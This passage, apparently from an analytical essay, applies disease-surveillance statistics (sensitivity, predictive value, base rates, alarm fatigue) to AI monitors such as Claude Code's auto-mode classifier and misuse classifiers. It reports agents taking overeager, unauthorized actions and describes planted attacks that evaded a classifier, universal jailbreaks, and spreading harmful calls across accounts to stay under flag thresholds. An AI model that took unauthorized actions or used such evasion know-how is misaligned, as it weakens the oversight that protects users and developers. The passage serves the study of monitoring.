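The remaining approach is to create the cases. If an evaluator inserts 100 true cases and the monitor flags 83, its sensitivity on those cases is 83%. Epidemiologists also test detection methods on synthetic outbreaks. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 63 evaluations and found that 73% used only real outbreaks, 17% only synthetic ones, and 10% both. Historical records may not list every outbreak that occurred, so an evaluator who relies on them may not know how many a method missed. With synthetic outbreaks, the evaluator knows the number and timing of the added cases, but somebody has to decide what an outbreak should look like, and real ones may look different. Watkins and colleagues recommend combining several approaches.

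Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on real and synthetic cases in March 2026. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions. That is only about nine misses, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. The synthetic cases were 1,000 attempts to send private data somewhere it should not go, many of them disguised. The classifier missed 5.7% of these, with an interval of about 4% to 7%.

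The 5.7% is the more precise figure, but it applies to data leaks, not overeager actions. Almost no user would want an agent to post a password to an unknown website, but a user may or may not want it to delete an old branch, so the classifier has to work out what the user meant. Testing a thousand more data leaks would not reduce the uncertainty about overeager actions.

Anthropic was candid to publish the 17% miss rate, which it calls "the honest number," but the true rate may be higher because of verification bias. Somebody had refused or flagged every action in the real set, so the set contains none that went unnoticed. Actions that people missed may well be harder for a classifier to recognize too.

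Planted cases are more realistic when they are inserted into real data. To test Anthropic's classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, much as epidemiologists add artificial outbreaks to real background data. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had evaded the classifier and kept another set secret. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the user's environment, and Apollo tested it again. On the secret set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the secret set are more important evidence, because a developer can improve its score on cases it has studied.

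### Why miss rates for one product range from 6% to 81%

Ji and colleagues published an independent test of auto mode in April 2026, soon after Anthropic published its own. The system let through 115 of the 142 unauthorized actions, a miss rate of 81%, compared with 17% in Anthropic's test. File edits that skipped the classifier explain only part of this gap, since the classifier also missed 70% of the actions it checked.

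The rest of the gap comes largely from the mix of cases. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 routine requests to cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services, delete stored files or remove old code branches. Some named the exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention." The researchers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, such as two jobs for the same ticket that belonged to different people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a model labeled each one using a fixed list of permitted targets. A person who checked 50 of these labels disputed six, and changing all six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

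Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, where forbidden targets are usually not so close to permitted ones. A monitor's overall miss rate is the average of its miss rates on each type of case, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose one overeager action in ten is as ambiguous as those in the independent test. If the classifier misses 70% of the ambiguous actions and 11% of the others, its overall miss rate is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 11%, or about 17%. If half the actions were ambiguous, the same classifier would miss about 40%. Both published figures can therefore be accurate, and Ji and colleagues say their result does not show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

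The mix of work also affects the overall miss rate in the independent test. The miss rate was 53% for canceling jobs and 93% for deleting stored files, and file deletion made up 84 of the 142 cases. If the four kinds of work had counted equally, the overall miss rate would have been 75%.

The case definition also explains some of the gap. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 requests in November on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of the unauthorized actions that the checkers read, Claude Code's checker missed 54%, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Codex's checker blocked 7% of the unauthorized actions and 10% of the authorized ones, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

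But the checkers often could not have known what the user had authorized. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. According to the answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so. Under Anthropic's principle that whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized, deleting anyone else's files would still count as a case. Others might say that the user gave a careless instruction and the checker made a reasonable guess.

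Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated which owner, environment and part of the software the agent could touch. They resubmitted the same recorded actions to the same checkers:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, with the rule stated | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
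| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Both kinds of error fell here, whereas most changes to a monitor reduce one and increase the other. This suggests that the main problem was missing information, not poor judgment. In a separate comparison of ten model settings, giving the checkers the results of the agent's earlier commands did not reduce misses under the original requests, but it reduced the average miss rate from 9% to 2% once the rules were explicit. A checker that knows the agent may cancel only Alex's jobs still has to find out which jobs are Alex's, and the earlier results can show this.

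The experiment also showed how a miss rate can mislead. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 unauthorized actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so its miss rate ranged from 42% to 67% with no change to the checker or the requests. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, the checker missed only one, because the model refused to answer every time the second stage called it and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another test, the number of authorized actions blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. A checker that blocks everything has 100% sensitivity, so a sensitivity figure means little without the false positive rate.

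Sensitivity also depends on whether a case counts as "detected" when the monitor recognizes the problem or only when it acts. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorized an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave low authorization ratings to 76 of 84 unauthorized actions (90%) but blocked only 62 (74%). It let some of the others through because it rated the risk as moderate, often on the grounds that the action was small or reversible.

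The table collects the miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode. The intervals are at 95% confidence.

| Test | Cases | Number | Missed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4–7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | 9–13% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 8–30% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier read | 24 | 54% | 33–74% |
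| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81% | 74–87% |

The cases changed more between dates than the classifier did, so the rows can't be read as a trend over time. The miss rate rises as it becomes harder to tell whether the user would have agreed to the action. To get a single miss rate for its own traffic, a company has to find out how common each type of case is there, which requires a sample of unflagged events.

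### Misuse classifiers and doctors' reports

Published figures for misuse classifiers also come from test sets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, gives the recall (sensitivity) of the classifiers that look for dangerous biology and cybersecurity content:

| Subject | User's prompt | Model's response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

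OpenAI deliberately made the test set difficult. It combined borderline conversations from real traffic, conversations that its investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior not yet seen in use. Subject experts and employees validated the examples. Sensitivity to ordinary, blatant misuse may well be higher than these figures. OpenAI does not give the number of examples, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals.

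In the cybersecurity row, the two monitors miss mostly the same cases. This reading assumes that OpenAI checked prompts and responses in the same conversations, and that "overall" means at least one of the checks raised a flag. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 5% of cases (25.1% of 20.2%), but both missed 19.4%. Nearly every conversation with a flagged prompt also had a flagged response, so checking the prompt added less than one percentage point. Capture-recapture would wrongly suggest that the two checks together had caught more than 99% of cases, when they had caught 80.6%.

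A fixed test set also cannot measure how well a classifier will do against people who keep trying new approaches. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards over several rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are techniques that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Developing one often took only hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific techniques, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The 80.6% is best read as sensitivity to the kinds of misuse that OpenAI had thought of by July.

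Disease surveillance systems often have much lower sensitivity than any of these figures. US doctors and laboratories must by law report certain diseases, but many cases go unreported. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) found that reporting was less than 50% complete for 49 of the 53 diseases evaluated. Cases can also be missed before the reporting stage, because patients have no symptoms, stay at home or receive the wrong diagnosis.

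A recall figure from a system card measures how well a classifier catches the examples it is given, so it resembles the sensitivity of a laboratory test more than the completeness of a state's disease reports. A fair comparison with completeness would use the share of all misuse on a company's products that the company eventually learns about, which a test set cannot measure. Recall figures therefore don't show that AI monitors work better than disease surveillance.

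The overall reporting rate for disease also depends on the mix of cases. *Infectious Disease Underreporting Is Predicted by Country-Level Preparedness, Politics, and Pathogen Severity* links under-reporting to the severity of the disease and to conditions in each country. A single completeness figure for "infectious disease" would therefore be about as uninformative as a single miss rate for "unauthorized actions."

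### What a system with low sensitivity can still show

Health departments continue to use such incomplete reports because many of their questions are about change. German and colleagues point out that a system with low sensitivity can still reveal trends if its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. Suppose a system detects 20% of cases. If the true number rises from 1,000 to 1,500, the recorded number rises from 200 to 300. Both increases are 50%, because the unknown 20% cancels out when one count is divided by the other. Similarly, an AI monitor that detects a fifth of unauthorized actions every month would be a poor safeguard, but it could still show whether a new model takes such actions more often than the last one.

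Very low sensitivity makes increases hard to detect even when it is constant, because the counts are small. At 2% sensitivity, the same increase would appear as a rise from 20 recorded cases to 30, which could easily be due to chance.

A jump in the count may only mean that detection has improved. OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, so a rise in blocks after the launch would not be evidence of more attackers. Epidemiologists often begin an outbreak investigation by ruling out explanations such as a new diagnostic test or a burst of publicity about the disease.

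## Predictive value and base rates: how many flags are real

The people who respond to a monitor's flags need to know what share of the flags are real. This share is the predictive value positive (PVP), or A/(A+B) in the two-by-two table. German and colleagues point out that PVP depends on how common the event is as well as on the test's accuracy.

### From error rates to predictive value

The number of cases caught (A) is the number of true cases times the sensitivity. The number of false alarms (B) is the number of harmless events times the false positive rate. Dividing both by the total number of events gives the formula:

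PVP = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

In Anthropic's own test, auto mode had a sensitivity of 83% to real overeager actions and a false positive rate of 0.4%. Anthropic did not publish a base rate, so the ones in this table are illustrative. The counts are per million commands.

| Base rate | True cases | Cases flagged | False alarms | PVP |
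|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.83 | 4,000 | 0.02% (about 1 flag in 4,800) |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row. PVP falls because there are fewer real cases to find among them.

This calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an event is a true case by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. For auto mode, that is 0.83/0.004, or about 208, so most of its flags are real only if more than about 1 command in 209 is a true case.

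When cases are rare, reducing false positives raises PVP much more than catching more cases does. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, perfect sensitivity would raise PVP only from 2.0% to 2.4%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 4.0%. For half the flags to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless command in 12,000.

The published figures suggest an upper limit on the base rate in Anthropic's traffic. A false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary commands means about 40 blocks. If Anthropic counted every block in that sample as a mistake, the sample can't have contained many true cases. Even if all 40 blocks were justified, a sensitivity of 83% would imply only about 48 true cases, or roughly 1 in 200 commands.

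### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security has had this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the example of a hypothetical small office network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000.

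Suppose a detector catches both intrusions and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It raises one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it catches both and has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and expected the problem to get worse as faster computers produced more harmless records.

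Axelsson assumed his numbers and acknowledged that real figures were hard to find, but his conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even with ten times as many intrusions, the detector would still need a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

More than 20 years later, Erbacher (2022) wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the problem remained and that people still did not understand how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands, whose task is similar to auto mode's. Its developers got far more false positives than they expected and later traced them to the base rate. They advised against tuning the detector to remove the false positives, because it would then miss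 more attacks, and preferred to have human analysts sort through the alerts.

That advice works only if there are enough analysts. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a million commands a day would produce about 4,000 false flags. If each took five minutes to check, the company would need about 42 people working eight-hour days.

Auto mode does not need analysts because, according to Anthropic, a false positive usually makes the agent retry only once. A PVP of 2% may be acceptable when a mistake has such a small effect, but it would be very hard to tolerate if every flag paged an employee.

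### Measuring PVP directly

A company can measure PVP without knowing the base rate by reviewing a random sample of its flags and counting how many are real. If reviewers confirm 34 of 200 flags, PVP is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 23%. This takes much less work than estimating sensitivity, which also requires searching through unflagged events.

The company can then work backward to estimate the base rate. If the monitor raises 4,826 flags per million commands and 17% are real, it has caught about 820 cases. At a sensitivity of 83%, there were about 990 cases in all, or roughly 1 in 1,000 commands. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the sensitivity figure, which may come from a different mix of cases.

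German and colleagues suggest calculating PVP separately for each data source and type of event. An overall PVP of 17% might combine one rule that is usually right with another that is almost always wrong. With separate figures, the company could identify the bad rule and fix or remove it.

PVP also depends on the reviewers' judgment. DiMolfetta (2026), in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*, reports that reviewers at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) twice dismissed a correct alert. If anyone had calculated PVP after either ruling, the intrusion would have counted as a false alarm.

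### Sepsis alerts: a common condition and a weak test

PVP can also be low because the test itself is weak. Epic Systems, a medical software company, sells a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
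|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The PVP was 12% (843/6,971). University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so it was not rare. But the model caught only 33% of cases and raised alerts in 17% of the other stays, so an alert raised the probability of sepsis only from 7% to 12%. With auto mode's error rates and the same base rate, about 94% of alerts would have been real. A PVP is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

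Epic had reported better results, with an area under the curve of 76% to 83%, while the Michigan researchers found 63%. This common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so a coin toss would score 50%. Much of the disagreement was about the case definition. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the CDC's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

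Later studies support the lower figure. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an area under the curve of 65%, though results varied greatly between hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases:

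| Health system | Base rate | False positive rate | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better, since the old one had a PVP of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. But the model had a higher PVP in Oregon than at MetroHealth, despite three times the false positive rate, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Similarly, if an AI company moved a monitor from a product that attracts a lot of misuse to one that attracts little, the share of real flags would fall even if the monitor worked equally well.

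PVP also depends on how soon the predicted event must happen for a flag to count as correct. When Wong and colleagues counted a high score as correct if sepsis began at any time during the stay, PVP was 13% to 26%. It fell to between 2% and 4% when sepsis had to begin within four hours. Both ranges are for individual scores, not patients.

### Two-stage screening

In medical screening, the confirmatory test works well partly because the disease is much more common among people who have already tested positive once.

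Auto mode's second stage has the same advantage. The first stage has a false positive rate of 8.5% and misses 6.6% of overeager actions. With both stages, the rates are 0.4% and 17%. This is what happens to a million commands at the illustrative base rate of 1 in 1,000:

| | True cases | Harmless commands | Share that are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commands | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 934 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
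| Blocked after the second stage | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |

The second stage keeps 830 of the 934 true cases that reach it, or about 89%, and misses the other 104. It cuts the number of harmless commands flagged from 84,915 to 3,996, or by about 95%. The 89% figure is uncertain because it comes from only about 49 overeager actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 77% to 95%.

A second test helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two tests each wrongly flag 5% of harmless commands. If their errors are unrelated, both will flag the same harmless command 0.25% of the time. But if the second test also flags half of the harmless commands that the first one flags, the combined false positive rate is 2.5%, ten times higher. A developer who measures two classifiers separately and multiplies their false positive rates will often underestimate the combined rate.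 Auto mode's 5% already includes the effect of shared errors, because it was measured on commands that the first stage had flagged.

Both of auto mode's stages read the same input and differ only in the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first's computation. But if a harmless command looks dangerous only because the input leaves out the results of earlier commands, more careful reasoning may not help. A third stage with the same input would probably repeat many of the second stage's mistakes, while a reviewer with the full record could correct some of them.

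### BioWatch: 149 alerts and no attacks

The US BioWatch program, which also tested in two steps, had trouble with shared errors. DHS set it up in 2003 to detect biological attacks by sampling the air in major cities. GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes the process. Laboratories screen each air filter for the DNA of several dangerous organisms. If the screen is positive, they test for other parts of the same organism's DNA, and only a second positive result counts as an alert.

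BioWatch produced 149 alerts from 2003 through 2014, and none was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from tests for the bacterium that causes tularemia, a potentially fatal disease. Scientists attributed these alerts to a harmless, naturally occurring relative of that bacterium. Before BioWatch, they had no reason to find out how common the relative was. Until late 2011, both steps of BioWatch's analysis used tests developed by the CDC, and the relative's DNA could trigger both.

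BioWatch's false positive rate was nevertheless very low. By 2015 it had about 600 air collectors, and most sites emptied them once a day, for about 220,000 samples a year. Even if the average over the 12 years was half that, the false positive rate was about 0.01%, far below auto mode's 0.4%. But because there were no attacks, the PVP was zero. Buehler and colleagues warned in 2004 that as long as terrorism was extremely unlikely, PVP "will remain near zero."

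Whether an alert is a false positive depends on what the system is meant to detect. DHS officials objected to calling BioWatch's alerts false positives because the system had detected something real, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Their objection is reasonable if a case means DNA that matches the test. But BioWatch is meant to detect attacks, and local officials sometimes deliberated for hours before disregarding an alert. Similarly, a misuse classifier that flags a student's homework on viruses has detected real virology, but the flag is false if the classifier is meant to find people who are making weapons.

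Between 2011 and 2012, BioWatch adopted a stricter cutoff for a positive result, screening tests that looked for different parts of the DNA, and a test designed to tell the tularemia bacterium from its harmless relatives. It had no more alerts through the end of 2014. GAO considered this consistent with an improvement but did not test whether the changes caused it, and the number of alerts had varied widely in earlier years for unknown reasons. Bacteria keep evolving, so BioWatch will probably need further adjustments.

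### Grouping events

A monitor can also improve its PVP by combining evidence from many events, as outbreak detection does. Ten harmful commands from one account are much harder to explain as ordinary mistakes than a single command is.

In the earlier example, a company's 1,000 accounts make 500,000 tool calls in a week, and 60 of those calls, from six accounts, are harmful. For simplicity, we can assume that every account makes 500 calls and each of the six makes ten harmful ones. With auto mode's error rates, the monitor would flag about 50 harmful calls and 2,000 harmless ones, for a PVP of 2.4%.

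Moving from calls to accounts raises the base rate 50-fold, but this does not automatically raise PVP. A harmless account makes so many calls that it gets an average of two false flags a week. The result depends on how many flags the company requires before it investigates an account:

| Flags required | Harmful accounts found (of 6) | Harmless accounts flagged (of 994) | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | about 860 | 0.7% |
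| 4 | 6 | about 140 | 4% |
| 8 | 5.6 on average | about 1 | 84% |

If a single flag triggers an investigation, the company investigates nearly every account. If it waits for eight flags, most of the accounts it investigates are harmful, and it still finds almost all of the harmful accounts.

The 84% is calculated as if false flags were spread randomly. In practice, they probably cluster, which makes the figure too high. A professional security tester might get eight in a morning because the monitor wrongly flags the same kind of work each time. Requiring more flags does little to remove these shared errors.

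An attacker can also divide harmful calls among more accounts. If the group that controls four of the harmful accounts spread its 40 harmful calls over ten accounts, about nine in ten of those accounts would get fewer than eight flags. The company would then have to work out which accounts belong together and count their flags as a group.

Auto mode counts denials by session and calls in a person after three in a row or 20 in total. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would need about 5,000 checked commands to reach 20 denials. If errors were unrelated, a given run of three harmless commands would be denied about once in 16 million tries. Such runs of denials are probably far more common, because an agent may respond to a denial by trying something similar.

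Suppressing repeated alerts discards the later ones instead of combining them with the first as evidence. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further sepsis alerts for eight hours after each one. Staff would have received far fewer alerts, but PVP would still have been low.

A system that looks for unusual groups also produces false signals because it checks many groups. Suppose a health department tracks ten kinds of symptoms at 20 hospitals and investigates any daily count so high that it would occur by chance only 1% of the time. With 200 counts a day, it can expect two false signals a day, or 730 a year. If it also detects one real outbreak a year, its PVP is 0.14%. A company that watches thousands of accounts for spikes would have the same problem.

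Raising the threshold reduces these signals but can delay detection. Buehler and colleagues note that a health department can also add a new type of data or use a better algorithm, which may improve sensitivity without reducing PVP. They count the discovery of natural outbreaks as a benefit of systems built to detect terrorism, so a false alarm about an attack can still be useful if it leads to the discovery of, for example, a food poisoning outbreak.

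### Whether silence is reassuring

Most events are not flagged. Predictive value negative (PVN), or D/(C+D), is the probability that an unflagged event is harmless. It is nearly always very high, which can be misleading. The table assumes a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a false positive rate of 0.4%.

| Sensitivity | PVN | True cases per 10,000 unflagged commands |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 99.90% | 10 |
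| 10% | 99.91% | 9 |
| 83% | 99.98% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 99.999% | 0.1 |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a monitor that misses nine cases in ten has a PVN of 99.91%, which is almost the same as having no monitor. Axelsson observed that intrusion detectors also have a PVN close to 100% when intrusions are rare, whatever their detection rate. Comparing the risk before and after a negative result is more informative. At auto mode's error rates, the absence of a flag reduces the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,900. In Oregon, the sepsis model's PVN was 97%, but about 94% of the patients did not have sepsis, so the absence of an alert roughly halved the risk.

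Developers also report that monitoring found nothing over a whole period, as Anthropic did when it said internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that its model took one malicious action last month. The monitor ran all month, and reviewers found that none of its flags were real. If the monitor and reviewers together would have caught such an action 83% of the time, the chance that one occurred falls to about 2%. If they would have caught it only 10% of the time, the chance is still 9%.

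A lack of flags is more reassuring if a misbehaving model would have acted many times, since the monitor would have had many chances to catch it. But repeated actions don't make detection more likely if the monitor can't recognize that type of action at all.

The absence of BioWatch alerts after 2012 is hard to interpret for the same reason. GAO found that DHS had no reliable information about the system's ability to detect an attack. DHS could not test the system by releasing dangerous organisms in a city, so it relied on laboratory chambers and harmless substitutes. Officials said the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had not specified how well it had to perform to do so. BioWatch also adopted a stricter cutoff in 2011, which reduces false alarms but could make real attacks easier to miss.

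Buehler and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims reassurance as a benefit of a surveillance system state who is reassured and about what, and estimate PVN to check whether the reassurance is justified. To follow this advice, an AI company would probably have to make narrower claims. "Our monitor found no sabotage" is much weaker evidence than "Our monitor found none of the five kinds of sabotage it had caught at least 90% of the time in tests with planted cases."

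## Alarm fatigue: what repeated false alerts do to the people who answer them

A correct flag does no good if the person who receives it ignores it. Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts after they have received many that needed no action. They may respond late, carelessly or not at all.

Low PVP often causes alarm fatigue, but either can occur without the other. An evaluator can calculate PVP without knowing who reads the flags, but measuring alarm fatigue requires data on how readers respond to real alerts and whether their response gets worse. Most of auto mode's blocks could be mistakes without tiring anyone, because the agent deals with them. Accurate alarms can also be tiring. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) examined 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast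 heart rhythm. In 93% of them, the episode was too short to need treatment.

Alarm fatigue lowers the sensitivity of the whole system. If a monitor flags 83% of cases and reviewers act on 70% of those flags, the company responds to 58% of cases. Buehler and colleagues recommend asking whether a health department ever failed to respond to a real event because false alarms had made it complacent or taken up its time.

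### Overload, habituation and distrust

People can become less responsive for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | What happens | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | People get more alerts than they have time to check | Fewer alerts or more staff |
| Habituation | People stop noticing an alert they have seen many times, even when they have time | Change how the alert looks, or retire it |
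| Learned distrust | People learn that most alerts are false and stop taking them seriously | More accurate alerts |

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate two possible causes of alert fatigue, overload and habituation. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City who received 1.3 million reminders about vaccinations, tests and other care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less responsive, so the number of alerts seemed to matter more than the amount of other work.

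If habituation were the main cause, clinicians should have responded well to a new reminder at first and then gradually less. This happened with only one of six new reminders, the one for flu shots, and many patients had probably already gotten a shot elsewhere by late in the season. However, the typical clinician was already getting more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have stopped noticing reminders in general before these six appeared. In a trial by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate did fall steadily, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial.

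Distrust is harder to isolate. Ancker and colleagues could not check a million alerts for usefulness, so they used repeated alerts as a stand-in for useless ones. Clinicians may have ignored repeats because they were overloaded or because they had learned that repeats were rarely worth reading. People sometimes respond to an alarm about as often as it has been right, which psychologists call probability matching. A reviewer who did this with a monitor whose PVP is 2% would look into only one flag in 50. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* describes a US survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff in which 78% said that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately.

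### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare, even if they have never heard a false alarm. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this also happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with known answers, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms in that workload showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session and missed only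 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a test, so the rarity of cancer may not fully explain the difference. But they would presumably be at least as careful with patients they believed were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items does not reliably change. The increase in the evidence they wanted was larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average.

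The share of targets among the flags a reviewer sees is the monitor's PVP. A reviewer whose flags have a PVP of 1% is in much the same position as the radiologists in the clinic, and may look straight at a real case and dismiss it. Most of this evidence comes from people searching images, and reading transcripts could be different. But if the effect is similar, raising PVP would both save time and make reviewers better at recognizing real cases.

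Someone who reads a random sample of unflagged sessions to look for cases the monitor missed has an even harder task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. When human readers find no cases in a sample, that result therefore needs the same correction for missed cases as a result from an imperfect model.

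### False alarms and overrides in hospitals

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurses with research training checked 12,671 alarms that signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false.

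These figures measure the burden on staff, not how staff responded to it. Drew and colleagues also describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

More evidence exists on how doctors respond to prescribing alerts, which warn them about allergies, doses and drugs that interact. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. These rates don't measure fatigue on their own, because many of the alerts deserved to be overridden. Where experts checked the reasons, they judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

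In a study by Nanji and colleagues, included in Poly and colleagues' review, clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. An AI company that looked only at the share of flags its reviewers dismiss could not tell whether those dismissals were mostly right or mostly wrong. To find out, it would have to give a sample of dismissed flags to a second reviewer who does not know the first decision.

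### How health departments handle statistical alarms

Health departments that use syndromic surveillance also sort through many false alarms. England's public health agency runs software that checks more than 12,000 sets of daily figures, such as calls to a medical helpline about fever in one region. Lake, Colón-González and colleagues (2019) analyzed 67,505 alarms the agency recorded from August 2013 to October 2015 in *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*. Only 62 led to an alert to public health colleagues, and another 380 led to further monitoring.

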